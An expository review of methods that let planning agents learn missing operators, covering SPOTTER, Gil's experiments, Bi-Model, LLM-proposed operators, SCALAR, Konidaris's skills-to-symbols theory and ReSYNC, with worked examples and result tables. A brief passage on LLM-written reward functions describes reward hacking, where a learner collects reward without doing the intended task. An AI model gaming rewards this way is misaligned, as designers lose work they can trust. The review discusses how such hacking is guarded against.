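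If the values for this smaller set are also high enough, GEN-PRECON keeps the set and intersects it with the visited states as well. It can stop at any time, and the sets become more general the longer it runs. Each set is a subset of a fluent state that the planner can reach, which satisfies the first requirement.

For the second requirement, GEN-PRECON uses an average. If S_σ is the set of all raw states in which the fluents σ hold, then

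value(σ) = average of max_a q(s, a) over all s in S_σ

and the program accepts σ if this exceeds a threshold τ, which is 0.9 in the experiments.

In the published algorithm, reaching the subgoal ends exploration, so a learner collects its reward of 1 at most once per exploration. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state from which the best behaviour takes n actions to reach the subgoal has a value of 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ once the table has converged. This is above 0.9 only if n is 11 or less. With a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for the final action is 1 − 0.9ᵏ after k updates, so it needs 22 updates to pass 0.9, and the entries for earlier actions need more.

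### An operator that SPOTTER discovered

Sarathy and colleagues publish one of the resulting operators in full. It has 145 preconditions, which fit on a page only in condensed form:

- Must be true (39): holding(agent, key); locked(door); obstructed(agent); nexttofacing(agent, obj0015); inroom(agent, …) for the key, the ball, the door and 32 numbered objects
- Must be false (106): handsfree(agent); holding(agent, ball); open(door); closed(door); atgoal(agent, goal); inroom(agent, …) for the goal square and 32 other numbered objects; nexttofacing(agent, …) for the key, the ball, the door, the goal square, the agent itself and 63 numbered objects
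- Effects: nexttofacing(agent, ball); handsfree(agent); inroom(agent, key); inroom(agent, door); locked(door); not holding(agent, key); not blocked(door)

The effects are the seven fluents from the regression. The numbered objects are presumably pieces of wall, so most of the preconditions are about which walls are in the agent's room and which it is not facing.

The preconditions include every fluent except blocked(door), so an operator for clearing a doorway can run whether or not anything is in the way. This looks like the result of a single intersection of two states that differ only in whether the door is blocked.

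The operator also, oddly, requires the agent to be holding the key, which it has to put down before it can lift the ball. To use this operator from a normal start, the agent would have to fetch the key, walk to one particular piece of wall, drop the key, move the ball, and then fetch the key again. This plan is valid but roundabout. The threshold may explain these preconditions. If only states within about 11 actions of the subgoal have values above 0.9, many ordinary starting positions are too far from the door, while that piece of wall may be close to it. GEN-PRECON accepts any starting point that the planner can reach, however inconvenient.

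A person could read this list but would learn very little from it about when moving the ball is useful. It also refers to a specific key, ball and door, so it is not a lifted operator. Most of the operators the engineers wrote for the same domain have two or three preconditions and apply to any object of the right type.

### What a high average can hide

A set of preconditions can pass the test even though the behaviour fails in some of the states it covers. Suppose a set covers 100 raw states. From 95 of them, the executor reaches the subgoal in five actions, so each has a value of about 0.96. From the other five it never reaches the subgoal, so each has a value of 0. The average is

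(95 × 0.96 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 0.912

and GEN-PRECON accepts the operator. It would still do so with six failing states, where the average is 0.902, but not with seven, where it is 0.893.

The planner has no record of the five exceptions and treats the operator as usable wherever the preconditions hold. By Sarathy and colleagues' definition, an accurate executor must work in every such state. The policy may be wrong in the failing states, or the learner may have hardly visited them, so that its table still contains zeros there.

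If a new operator fails from five of 100 states, its failure rate in a plan may not be 5%, because the previous executor determines where it starts. If an executor for walking to the wall always stops in the same cell, and that cell is one of the five, the new operator will fail every time it follows that executor. The program may also not detect the failure, because it checks the next operator's preconditions only after the current executor stops, and the executor stops only when its subgoal holds. An agent in one of the five states would therefore keep going until some outside limit ended the episode.

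The test can also wrongly reject a reliable behaviour. If the executor succeeds from all 100 states but needs 15 actions each time, the average is 0.99¹⁴, or about 0.87, which is too low for GEN-PRECON to accept.

Both errors arise because the value of a state combines how likely the behaviour is to succeed with how long it takes, and the average then mixes good states with bad ones. In *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2023) address both problems by training a second value function alongside the one that controls the agent. It has no discounting and counts only success, so its value for a state is the probability that the current policy will reach its subgoal from there. They then compare each state with the threshold separately, so an option may start in a state if the probability of success from there is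 high enough.

SPOTTER could not adopt this directly, because a planner needs preconditions written as fluents, and there may be no combination of fluents that separates the five bad states from the 95 good ones. But it could require the executor to succeed from every state the preconditions cover. This would be easy to check in a deterministic world, at least with a simulator that can start from any state, because the executor would either always succeed or always fail from a given state. The program would need more training before it accepted any operator, and a single difficult state could delay an otherwise useful one.

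Bagaria and colleagues also point out that if an agent rules out a state too early, because its policy still fails there, it stops practising from that state and the policy may never improve. They therefore also admit states that the agent has rarely tried or where its success rate is changing. SPOTTER is less exposed to this problem because its learners use experience from exploration and do not depend on running their own policies. It can therefore keep learning about a state that no operator covers yet.

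### Three puzzles

Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER on three puzzles in a fixed order, running the whole sequence ten times.

The first puzzle leaves out the ball, and the planner can solve it from almost every start. The second is the same puzzle with the ball. The third also has the ball, but the agent has to reach a green square in the far corner of the room behind the door. The agent had 10,000 episodes for the first puzzle, 20,000 for the second and 10,000 for the third, and it kept any operators it had found in the second. The probability of a random action started at 0.9 and fell towards 0.05.

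SPOTTER discovered the missing operator in the second puzzle, in far fewer episodes than three Q-learning agents without a planner needed to master the task. In the third puzzle, it used the operator from the start. Its rewards did not drop when the goal changed, and it never returned to learning or to GEN-PRECON. The planner combined "move the ball" with the steps for opening the door and walking to the square.

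This result is also some evidence about the averaging problem. An executor that got stuck would not have triggered new learning, for the reason given above, but it would have lowered the rewards. So the operators the planner chose seem to have worked in practice, though Sarathy and colleagues do not report how often each executor succeeded from the states its preconditions cover.

The third puzzle is a fairly easy test of transfer, because the ball and the door are where they were before and only the goal is different. Sarathy and colleagues also ordered the puzzles so that the agent would learn the operator before it needed it for the new goal. They suggest that a future system could arrange such a sequence automatically. Still, the experiment shows that a planner can reuse a behaviour the agent learned while pursuing a different goal, which would not be possible with a policy trained only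 to open the door.

### Waiting for better preconditions

SPOTTER normally adds an operator to the planning domain as soon as it passes the threshold. In a separate experiment on the second puzzle, Sarathy and colleagues let SPOTTER continue learning for 50,000 episodes to see whether the preconditions would improve. SPOTTER recorded new operators every 50 episodes and left out any that were more specific versions of earlier ones.

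By episode 29,500, a single learner had produced 9,049 operators, and it produced no more after that. They all had the same effects and policy and differed only in their preconditions. One reason there are so many is that an operator's preconditions are a list of fluents that must all hold. Such a list cannot express "holding the key or standing by the door", so each alternative needs its own operator.

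The preconditions became shorter in two waves. More general operators quickly followed the first ones, but progress stalled a little after episode 10,000 because further gains required thorough exploration of states that the agent rarely visited. For a while, new operators had more preconditions than the existing ones. Once the values of enough of these states had risen, a second wave produced operators more general than any in the first.

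Sarathy and colleagues say that one operator *dominates* another if its preconditions are a strict subset of the other's, so that it applies wherever the other does and in other cases. By episode 30,000, later operators had dominated almost all the others, and nearly all the undominated operators came from the last few thousand episodes. They conclude that running SPOTTER for longer before adding operators yields "strictly better" ones.

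A more general operator covers more raw states, but it isn't necessarily more reliable, because GEN-PRECON checks only the average over those states. Suppose the specific version covers 50 states and works in all of them, while the general version covers those and 50 more but fails in five of the added states. The general version dominates even though it is less reliable. The experiment measured the number of preconditions, so it can't show how often this happened.

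Waiting also delays the benefit, because an agent that adds its first operator immediately can plan a solution to the puzzle from at least some starting points, even if it has to visit a piece of wall on the way. The agent could combine the two approaches by using an early operator until it finds a better one, but Sarathy and colleagues did not test this.

### Where the method stops working

All three puzzles are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Sarathy and colleagues believe SPOTTER could handle chance but would need a better measure of confidence in its operators. In the puzzles, a value of 0.8 can mean certain success after about 23 actions. In a world with chance, it could also mean an 80% probability of succeeding immediately, and the planner should treat these two cases very differently.

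The method also depends on tables. GEN-PRECON averages over individual states, which is possible in a small grid but not for a robot arm whose joints can take any position. Replacing the table with a neural network would let SPOTTER learn in such settings, but it would then need another way to generate preconditions.

The most severe limit is that a learned executor only lists the best action for each exact layout of the grid. If the door moved up or down by one cell between the second puzzle and the third, an operator learned in the second would be useless in the third, because the agent would be in states missing from the executor's table. The fluents do not record the door's position, so a sufficiently general version of the operator would still appear to apply. The planner would put it into a plan as before, but the executor would have no basis for choosing an action because all its actions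 would have the same value of zero.

Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the agent might learn small programs instead of tables, since a program such as "go to the ball, pick it up, and put it down away from the door" would work in any layout. ReSYNC, by Li, Mishra and colleagues, also rewards its learner for reaching plannable states. It trains neural networks on the features of only the two objects involved in a failure, so that the robot can apply the skill to other objects of the same types.

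## Can the operator be written first and its behaviour learned afterwards?

SPOTTER cannot write an operator until it has reached a plannable state by exploration. That works in a small grid, but a robot arm that moves at random will almost never open a drawer and take something out of it.

Some systems first guess the missing operator, use the planner to check whether it would make a plan possible, and then train a policy to achieve its effects. This gives the learner a definite target from the start. But if the guess is wrong, the learner may spend all its training on a behaviour that is useless or impossible.

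### Guessing by analogy

Researchers wrote programs that guess operators long before they combined planning with reinforcement learning. *Learning New Planning Operators by Exploration and Experimentation* (Gil, 1993) gives the example of a metalworking planner that has to make a hole in a part. Its drilling operator needs a high-helix drill bit, and none is available.

The program looks up the missing bit in a hierarchy of object types and finds that a twist bit is also a drill bit. It then writes an operator for drilling with a twist bit, which at first contains only the types of the objects and the desired effect, a hole. Next it tries the action. If no hole appears, the program experiments to find out which of the original operator's other preconditions to add. If that fails too, it tries another type of bit or another type of machine.

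Once the action has worked, further experiments fill in the remaining preconditions and effects. In Gil's example, the finished operator does not need the cutting fluid that the original one required. It also lists effects that the first guess left out, such as burrs on the part.

Another of Gil's methods removes requirements from an existing operator. Suppose the operator for cutting with a circular saw requires cutting fluid and produces a smaller part with a smooth surface. If the goal is only a smaller part and there is no fluid, the program tries the cut without fluid and removes the smooth surface from the predicted results.

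Gil deliberately starts with too little detail because experiments can add what is missing, whereas a more detailed guess may contain errors. None of the methods is guaranteed to work, and "only the external execution of a proposed operator can prove its correctness".

Gil (1994), in *Learning by Experimentation*, tested EXPO, a program that refines existing operators. When an action fails unexpectedly, EXPO looks for facts that were true every time the action succeeded and runs experiments to find out which of them matters. Gil randomly deleted 20% of the preconditions from a robot domain with 14 operators. After training on 40 problems, EXPO could carry out its plans for all the test problems, although it had not recovered every deleted precondition.

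Gil simulated the experiments for completely new operators by hand because they were not yet automated. The method also produces no executors. It assumes that the machine can already carry out the drilling action with any bit, so the planner lacks only a description of that action. A robot that has never opened a drawer also needs to learn the behaviour.

### Planning in an imaginary domain

*Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, by Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, combines guessed operators with reinforcement learning. It uses HyGOAL's simulated task of moving a can between bins despite changes such as a locked door. HyGOAL writes any new operator after training. Lorang and colleagues define the operator's preconditions as the fluents at the point of failure, and its effects as the fluents that have changed by the end. The newer system, Bi-Model, writes provisional operators during training and uses them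 to guide the learner.

Whenever the agent's actions change the fluents, the program creates a provisional operator. The changed fluents become its effects, its preconditions come from the state before the change, and its cost is the number of steps the agent took. If two provisional operators have the same effects, the program merges them, removes the preconditions on which they disagree and keeps the lower cost. For example, if the agent gets through a doorway once with the light on and once with it off, and the door is open both times, the merged operator requires an open door but applies whether the light is on or off.

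The program then lifts each operator. If the agent has picked up an apple, it now has an operator pick(?object), so the planner can include picking up an orange in a plan even though the agent has never done this. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz call the resulting planning domain "imaginary" because its plans may contain untried steps. The program builds a new imaginary domain after each change to the environment.

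Lifting can also bring back the step that has just failed. In the paper's example, a robot can no longer reach a table because a door is closed. It may still be able to reach a chair or the kitchen, so the program could learn a lifted operator from those movements:

- reach(?location)
- Effect: at(?location)

The planner would apply this to the table and return a one-step plan, which is no help. The program therefore adds a precondition based on the failure:

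- reach(?location)
- Precondition: ?location is not the table
- Effect: at(?location)

The agent does not yet know that the door is the problem. It has to get to the table at least once in the changed environment, and to find out that the door must be open for this to work. The program can then add a separate operator:

- reach(table)
- Precondition: open(door)
- Effect: at(table)

If the agent has also observed a transition that opens the door, the planner can now chain the two. But until the agent has reached the table, the imaginary domain contains no way to get there, so the planner can give little guidance when the agent needs it most.

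### Rewards from a plan and from surprise

The program turns each imaginary plan into a *reward machine*, which tracks the agent's progress through a sequence of stages and rewards it for completing each one. For the table, one stage could be opening the door and the next reaching the table. The agent gets a reward for opening the door even if it goes no further in that episode.

The stages are written as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz give the example of an arm that has to turn on a light, pick up an object and put it down elsewhere:

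E(light_on) ∧ X(E(picked)) ∧ X(E(placed ∧ ¬picked))

E means "eventually" and X means "from the next step". The three events are meant to happen in sequence, but the formula does not strictly fix their order, because each part can become true independently of the others. It would have to nest the parts so that picking up the object counts only after the light is on. The program generates formulas for the plan one transition at a time, which may keep the stages in order in practice.

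When a step does not complete a stage, the agent receives a *curiosity bonus* instead. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the bonus is the squared distance between the prediction ŝ and the actual next state s′:

bonus = ‖ŝ − s′‖²

If the network predicts that the arm will move forwards and an unexpected door stops it, the error is large and so is the bonus. As the network learns about the door, the bonus shrinks and the agent has more reason to explore elsewhere. Exploring also helps the planner, because unfamiliar states may contain new transitions from which to write operators.

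A plan in the imaginary domain may lead to a dead end, so the program adjusts the costs of the plan's operators. If the average reward over five episodes has improved, it divides their costs by 1.05; otherwise, it multiplies them by 1.05. After about 14 adjustments without improvement, the costs have doubled, and the planner may find a lower-cost plan with different stages.

When the policy succeeds often enough, the program derives the final operator from the trained executor. The imaginary operators influence what the agent learns, but the agent does not use them to describe the result. If training runs out of episodes before that, the algorithm still returns an operator, and the agent finds out whether it works by executing it.

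### How well the guidance works

Lorang (2026), in *Breaking Task Impasses Quickly*, gives average success rates over ten training runs for each change to the task:

| Change | Bi-Model | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hole | 76% | 38% |
| Elevated | 100% | 88% |
| Obstacle | 71% | 65% |
| Locked door | 92% | 89% |
| Light off | 80% | 77% |

Only the first two differences are large. The smallest are hard to interpret because another part of the same table gives HyGOAL a success rate of 80% with the light off, the same as Bi-Model's. The 2025 paper says that Bi-Model adapted faster than the other systems in four of the five scenarios, but in Lorang's figures it was faster than the best baseline in only two.

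Lorang, Lu and Scheutz also tested each source of reward alone, and the combination did best. With only curiosity, the agent had trouble with the hole, whose shape was hard to predict and whose position varied slightly. It also explored too much when the light was off, because the sensor gave a flat reading until the light came back on. With only the reward machine, the agent struggled with the obstacle, where the detector registered too few changes for the program to write useful operators. It also struggled with the locked door, because the planner could not use a rare transition such as unlocking the door until the agent had come across it. HyGOAL adapted faster than even the complete system in the locked-door scenario, probably for the same reason.

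These tests do not measure how many of the imaginary operators were correct. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz acknowledge that the program tests the operators that failed but does not verify the ones it infers. Even if the agent can pick up an apple, it may not be able to pick up an orange. They propose that the agent try out its inferred operators in the real environment, much as Gil's program did. Planning also slows as the collection of operators grows, a problem they only partly solved by replanning less often as training continues.

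### Asking a language model for the operator

Bi-Model must observe a transition before it can write an operator for it, but a language model can suggest that drawers open without first observing one being opened.

*LEAGUE* (2022), by Cheng and Xu, uses a planner's operators to guide reinforcement learning and reuses the learned skills in new tasks. *LEAGUE++* (2024) adds a language model to write the reward functions, among other things. *Novelty Adaptation Through Hybrid Large Language Model (LLM)-Symbolic Planning* (2026), by Lu, Lorang and colleagues, also uses a language model to find missing operators.

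In their hardest task, a simulated robot has to put a coffee pod into a coffee machine. The pod is in a closed drawer, and the robot has no operators for drawers. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It gives OpenAI's o3 model the current state, the goal, the new object and the existing operators, and asks for one missing operator that the robot could carry out now. It takes five samples and keeps the most frequent answer, such as open-drawer(drawer, gripper).
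2. The program fills in the preconditions from the current fluents about those two objects. The language model lists the effects in the order in which they should happen, first grasped(drawer) and then open(drawer).
3. The program lifts the operator, and a symbolic planner searches for a plan that uses it. It finds none, because the robot still cannot take anything out of a drawer.
4. The program works out which states the robot could reach in one step, including the one with the drawer open, and asks the language model again from there. This time it suggests pick-up-from-drawer, and the planner finds a complete plan.

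The planner checks that the robot could reach the goal if the operator worked as described, but not that the operator can work. An operator for taking the pod straight out of the closed drawer would pass this check and give a shorter plan. Only the instructions to the language model and the vote among five samples guard against such operators.

### Training one effect at a time

The robot then carries out the plan until it reaches an operator without an executor. The operator's ordered effects become subgoals for reinforcement learning. For the drawer, the robot first learns to grasp the handle and then to pull it.

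For each subgoal, a smaller language model writes three reward functions. Each measures progress at every step on a scale from −1 to 1, for example by how much closer the gripper has moved to the handle. The penalty for moving away is about as large as the reward for moving closer, which should stop the learner from collecting rewards by going back and forth, as Goel and colleagues' early agents did.

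The program adds a bonus for each effect that holds and increases the scale tenfold from one effect to the next. While the robot is learning to pull the drawer open, a step can earn the following:

- between −1 and 1 if the robot is not holding the handle
- 10, plus or minus up to 10 for progress, if it is holding the handle but the drawer is not yet open
- 110 if it is holding the handle and the drawer is open

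During the first phase, the robot receives no reward for opening the drawer, so it learns mainly to grasp the handle. The reward also strongly favours keeping hold of the handle while the robot pulls.

A separate learner trains with each of the three reward functions. The program discards functions that crash and regularly eliminates the one whose learner achieves the subgoal least often. The best function then becomes the starting point for three new ones that cover the next subgoal. The program compares learners by how often they achieve the subgoal because a badly written function might give high rewards for movements that never open the drawer.

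### Finding the operator and learning it

Lu and colleagues tested the method on the task described above and three others, in which a lid covers a pot, a nut is on an unfamiliar peg, or the coffee pod is in an open box. For comparison, they trained agents that explored until they reached a plannable state, as SPOTTER does. Each agent had up to a million steps. The last column gives the success rate of the policies trained for the new operators.

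| Task | Language model and planner found the operators | Exploration found a plannable state | Success of learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on pot | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs | 99% |
| Nut on peg | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 89% |
| Pod in box | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| Pod in drawer | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 99% for opening the drawer, 99% for taking out the pod |

Exploration worked with the pot because an arm can knock a lid off by accident. In the other tasks, it found nothing in over seven hours, while the language model and planner took between 45 seconds and about 11 minutes. Those times cover only finding a target, not learning the behaviour. The drawer took longest and was the only task that needed two new operators. Newer language models have since outperformed o3, so seven out of ten is unlikely to be the limit for this kind of task.

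The success rates are for individual operators, and Lu and colleagues give no figure for the complete tasks. A rough estimate for the drawer task is 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 69%, assuming the robot's existing skills never fail and the errors are independent.

Two other types of learner received the same operators but simpler rewards. One got a reward only when all the effects held, and succeeded at most 14% of the time. The other, which used a reward machine with a bonus for each effect, reached 58% with the lid and at most 13% on the other operators. So a correct operator with its effects in the right order was not enough. Most of the improvement seems to come from the detailed reward functions, which measure whether the robot is getting closer to a subgoal it has never reached. The comparison does not show how Bi-Model would have done, because the reward-machine learner had no curiosity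 bonus.

### What a wrong guess costs

The best evidence about wrong guesses comes from *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its agent plays Craftax, a survival game where it must gather materials and make tools before it can mine a diamond. A language model reads the game's instructions and proposes operators, and reinforcement learning trains a policy for each one. The language model then corrects its operators by comparing them with records of successful attempts.

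Its first guesses were too cautious, requiring the agent to collect 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before looking for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Collecting too much wastes time, but the agent can still succeed. It found a diamond in 67% of episodes without corrections and 88% with them.

Guessing too low is much worse. Zabounidis and colleagues changed the game so that a crafting table required three pieces of wood instead of two. The agent needs a table early, and almost everything else depends on it. With the old operators, its success rate fell to 0.7%. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with no operators succeeded 33% of the time in the same modified game, so here a wrong operator was worse than none. When the language model could correct the operators, the success rate was 87%.

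The corrections need evidence from the whole attempt. Suppose an iron pickaxe takes three pieces of iron, but the operator lists only two. The agent will usually fail but will occasionally find a third piece nearby and succeed. If the language model were given only the start and end of that attempt, it would infer that two pieces are enough. The full record shows the agent picking up the third. When the model changes an operator, the program discards the partly trained policy and trains a new one, so a late correction wastes a lot of training. If there are no successes to learn from, the model has to revise the operator using failed attempts.

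In Lu and colleagues' method, when an operator fails, the program starts over and prompts the language model for suggestions again. The published prompt has no place to record what went wrong, so the model may well return the same suggestion.

Reward functions can be wrong too. An earlier version of *SCALAR* warns that using a single reward function written by a language model can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the learner collects rewards without doing what the designer wanted. Training with three competing reward functions reduces this risk but does not help if the operator is wrong, because all three reward the same effects.

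A definite target also rules out solutions that nobody thought of. The robot arm of Vats and colleagues learned to straighten a box against the back of a shelf, which a language model might not have suggested. But an exploring robot gets full credit for knocking the lid off the pot, whereas the operator pick-up-lid-from-pot requires it to be holding the lid at the end. The more restrictive target is probably better in a kitchen.

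How much a guess restricts the learner also depends on how the program checks it. Lu and colleagues' system counts an effect as achieved only if it finds no unintended changes to other objects. The check uses exact information from the simulator, which a real robot would have to replace with its own perception. SCALAR checks only that the desired effects hold. It assumes that the agent uses up the materials listed in the operator and no others, although training several skills together can penalise waste that makes a later skill fail.

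A guessed operator is also limited to the fluents that the detector recognises. Lu and colleagues assume that the existing predicates can describe any missing operator and that the robot can classify the new object correctly. The language model can suggest open-drawer because the domain already has a predicate for open containers and the robot recognises a drawer as a container.

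## What if the planner's vocabulary cannot describe the learned behaviour?

The robot in the earlier example has to take a hammer out of a closed drawer but has no predicate for "open". Suppose it learns to pull the drawer open whenever reaching for the hammer fails. The recovery works, but the planner cannot use it in advance. An operator for pulling would have no effects that the planner can represent, so the planner would have no reason to include it in a plan.

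If the hammer is in the drawer, this causes one failed reach. It matters more when the robot has to put the hammer *into* a closed drawer. By the time it discovers that the drawer is closed, it is holding the hammer and has no free gripper for the handle. It needed to open the drawer before picking up the hammer, and only a planner that can represent "open" could have planned that order.

Neither SPOTTER nor the language model in Lu and colleagues' system could write a useful operator here, because both use only the predicates they start with. The robot needs to find a new predicate that helps with planning, unlike one for the colour of the drawer.

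### Where a skill can start and where it can end

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, worked out which symbols a planner needs for a given set of skills. They define a symbol as a name for a set of low-level states and a test for whether a state is in that set. For example, "open" would name all the states in which the drawer is far enough out.

For each skill, the planner needs the set of states in which the skill can start and the set in which it can end. Suppose the robot begins somewhere in a set Z₀ and runs two skills with start sets I₁ and I₂. The plan is certain to work if and only if

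Z₀ ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

where Z₁ contains every state in which the first skill might stop after starting in Z₀. Longer plans repeat the check at each step. Konidaris and colleagues prove that a planner that can represent these sets can decide whether any sequence of skills is certain to work, and that it cannot do so without them.

For example, suppose the robot can reach the hammer only if the drawer is at least 20 cm open. If pulling always leaves the drawer between 22 and 28 cm open, the end set lies inside the next start set and the plan is sound. If pulling leaves it between 18 and 28 cm open, the two sets only partly overlap, and the plan will sometimes fail. The subset test rejects any plan that can fail this way, while SPOTTER's average over states would allow some such failures.

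A skill's end set may depend on where the skill starts. For example, a skill for walking through whichever door the robot is facing can end in several different rooms. Konidaris and colleagues would split it into one skill per door, so that each skill's end set hardly depends on where it starts.

The symbols the planner needs therefore depend on the robot's skills. In one of their examples, a robot that drives to the middle of a wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If it instead follows walls until it reaches a corner, it needs symbols for corners, even though the room is the same. By the same reasoning, a robot that learns to pull drawers may need a symbol it did not need before.

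### Masks

Most skills change only a small part of the world. Konidaris and colleagues give each skill a *mask*, a list of the low-level variables that it changes. To predict the result of a skill o from a set of states X, the program discards what it knew about the variables in the mask, keeps the rest and adds the skill's end set:

result(X, o) = end(o) ∩ forget(X, mask(o))

This applies the same frame assumption to measured variables such as positions and angles, and the program can learn the mask by comparing states before and after the skill runs. It also handles some indirect changes. For example, whether a hammer is within reach depends on the positions of both the hammer and the robot, so if the robot drives away, the program withdraws "within reach" but keeps its information about the hammer's position.

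A skill's mask, the set of state variables it changes, can differ between situations. In a simulated playroom, moving the agent's eye changes how much light it perceives only if the lamp is on, so Konidaris and colleagues split that skill in two. Pulling a drawer would need a similar split, because it also moves anything inside.

### When the sets are uncertain

A robot has to learn these sets from examples, and small errors can make the subset test useless. In the playroom, the agent can press a button only when its hand is within 0.05 units of it, and the skill for moving the hand stops at exactly that distance. If the learned end set is slightly too wide, the test rejects a plan that works.

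Konidaris and colleagues therefore replace the sets with probabilities. The start set becomes a function that gives the probability that the skill can run from each state, and the end set becomes a distribution over states. The probability that the robot can carry out a plan of n skills is

P = ∏ⱼ ∫ P(s ∈ Iⱼ) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds, for j = 1 to n

Each integral is the chance that the next skill can start, averaged over the states the robot might be in after the earlier skills. If pulling is equally likely to leave the drawer open by any distance from 18 to 28 cm, the robot has an 80% chance of being able to reach the hammer. If it has a 90% chance of being able to pull the drawer, the plan's chance is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

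The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot that moved a bottle between a cupboard and a cooler. The robot had hand-written skills but no symbols. It learned symbols for conditions such as the cupboard being open from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand. A planner then used these symbols to find plans in about 5 milliseconds. To move the bottle into the cupboard, the robot first opened the cooler, switched off a light that dazzled its camera and opened the cupboard. It picked up the bottle only after these steps because it needed both hands free for the doors.

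Some of the learned effects were wrong. One operator gave driving from the cooler to the cupboard a 4% chance of flipping the light switch. The robot had never flipped the switch while driving; an error in compressing its camera data made it look as though the switch had moved. So a learned model can include side effects that don't exist, as well as miss real ones.

Each symbol also applied only to particular objects, so a robot working in an office would have to learn separately what happens when it picks up each object in each place. The robot must also have its skills before the method starts, although it could acquire them by learning.

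### ReSYNC: learning the skill and the predicate

ReSYNC, the system by Li, Mishra and colleagues, learns both the skill and the predicates that describe it. It trains in stages, each with ten tasks that cause the same kind of failure. In the first stage of the drawer domain, the robot fails to reach the hammer because the drawer isn't open far enough. In the second, a block beside the hammer also gets in the way.

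Ten failures are too few for reinforcement learning, so ReSYNC generates more. It measures where the drawer was relative to the hammer in each failure and fits a Gaussian distribution to these relative positions. It then samples from the distribution to place the drawer in new scenes and runs the planner. Scenes where the robot fails again become starting points for practice.

ReSYNC learns with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a widely used method that makes small changes to a neural network so that it favours actions that earned more reward than expected. Each attempt lasts 16 steps in the drawer domain. An attempt succeeds if the planner can complete the task from the final state. ReSYNC also trains a classifier that determines when the new skill should stop.

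### Learning a predicate without labels

Nobody tells the robot in which states the drawer is open, so it has no labels for learning the predicate. ReSYNC gets around this by guessing how each skill affects the predicate, a method from *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025).

A guess assigns one of three values to each skill: +1 if the skill makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes the predicate false, and 0 if it leaves the predicate unchanged. For the drawer, a good guess is +1 for pulling and 0 for every other skill. A neural network then learns a test that fits the guess. The test should output 0 before every pull and 1 afterwards, and its output should be the same before and after any other skill.

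If the guess is wrong, the network usually cannot satisfy it on unseen examples, and the program discards the candidate. ReSYNC allows nonzero values only for the new skill, the skill that failed and the skill that follows the recovery. Three possible values for each of these three skills give 27 patterns to try for a predicate with given argument types.

Several candidates may remain. The program adds them to the vocabulary one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves planning. It judges this by whether the resulting operators can reproduce the recorded sequences of skills, and by how much the planner has to search to find those sequences. The researchers call the result "IsOpen", but the robot has only a network that turns the features of certain objects into true or false.

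*SkillWrapper* (2025) proves that a correct model built from invented predicates is sound, meaning its plans will work, and complete, meaning it includes every sequence of skills that reaches the goal. Li, Mishra and colleagues give no comparable proof for ReSYNC, which keeps whichever predicates score well on its recorded data.

With the new predicate, ReSYNC can write operators for both the pull and the skill that failed. In an example plan from its block-stacking domain, the robot first runs a shortened version of the failed reach, which stops just before the point of failure. It then runs the learned skill, called "Punch", and finally the original reach. The robot needs the shortened reach because it practised Punch only from states on the verge of failure and has to get to such a state before using the skill.

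### Is the drawer open, or is the hammer in an open drawer?

In the practice data, the robot always pulls the drawer open to get at the hammer. A network trained on these scenes could learn either "the drawer is open" or "the hammer is in an open drawer", because both would fit the data perfectly. But only the first predicate is true of an empty open drawer. If the robot had to put something into an empty drawer, a planner with only the second predicate couldn't represent that the drawer is ready.

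ReSYNC therefore creates scenes in which the two predicates differ. It has already recorded where the drawer was relative to the hammer before each pull, and it now records where the drawer was afterwards too. It then places the drawer in the same relative positions around other objects or locations, such as the place where the hammer should go. Some of these scenes contain an open drawer with no hammer in it, which rules out "the hammer is in an open drawer". In others, the drawer is closed and the robot has to pull it for a new purpose. ReSYNC adds the successful attempts to the training data.

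### How well it works

Li, Mishra and colleagues tested ReSYNC in four simulated domains:

- Icy Transport: a car-like robot carries objects through doorways with ice or mud on the floor.
- Blocked Stacking: a robot in a two-dimensional world stacks blocks with obstacles in the way.
- Cluttered Drawer: a mobile robot retrieves or puts away a hammer.
- Rearrange: a mobile robot moves household objects to places that large objects are blocking.

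Each system was trained with five random seeds and run on 50 tasks in each scenario. The unseen tasks rearrange the training scenes, for example by putting the closed drawer where the hammer has to go.

The table gives success rates on unseen tasks after the first stage. "Recovery only" is RecoveryChaining, the method of Vats and colleagues, with ReSYNC's learned skills and failure detectors. It runs a learned skill after a failure but does not plan with it. The next column adds learned predicates but not the resampled scenes. In the last column, a neural network learned to choose skills by imitating the same data ReSYNC used for its predicates.

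| Domain | ReSYNC | Recovery only | Predicates without resampled scenes | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy Transport | 76% | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| Blocked Stacking | 76% | 4% | 70% | 8% |
| Cluttered Drawer | 96% | 1% | 59% | 0% |
| Rearrange | 57% | 0% | 48% | 0% |

In the drawer domain, recovery alone succeeded 68% of the time on tasks like those in training, so a poor skill does not explain the 1% success rate on unseen tasks. In those tasks, the robot reaches the closed drawer with the hammer in its gripper, and the skill was never trained from that situation.

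Most of the improvement comes from having predicates at all. Resampled scenes add a great deal in the drawer and ice domains but only 6 to 9 percentage points in the other two. Results for Icy Transport varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 16 and 18 points for the two versions with predicates.

These tasks are unseen in a fairly narrow sense. ReSYNC generates its extra scenes by moving the drawer to other objects and places, and the researchers made the test tasks in much the same way, so the robot has probably practised in similar scenes. This practice cannot fully explain the robot's success, because the imitating network learned from the same scenes and almost always failed. The planner seems to be essential for putting the skills in a new order.

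Li, Mishra and colleagues also gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with pictures of the scene, the incomplete operators and one solved example. It had to produce each plan in a single attempt without feedback, and it succeeded in 29% of the unseen drawer tasks. That is a hard test, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

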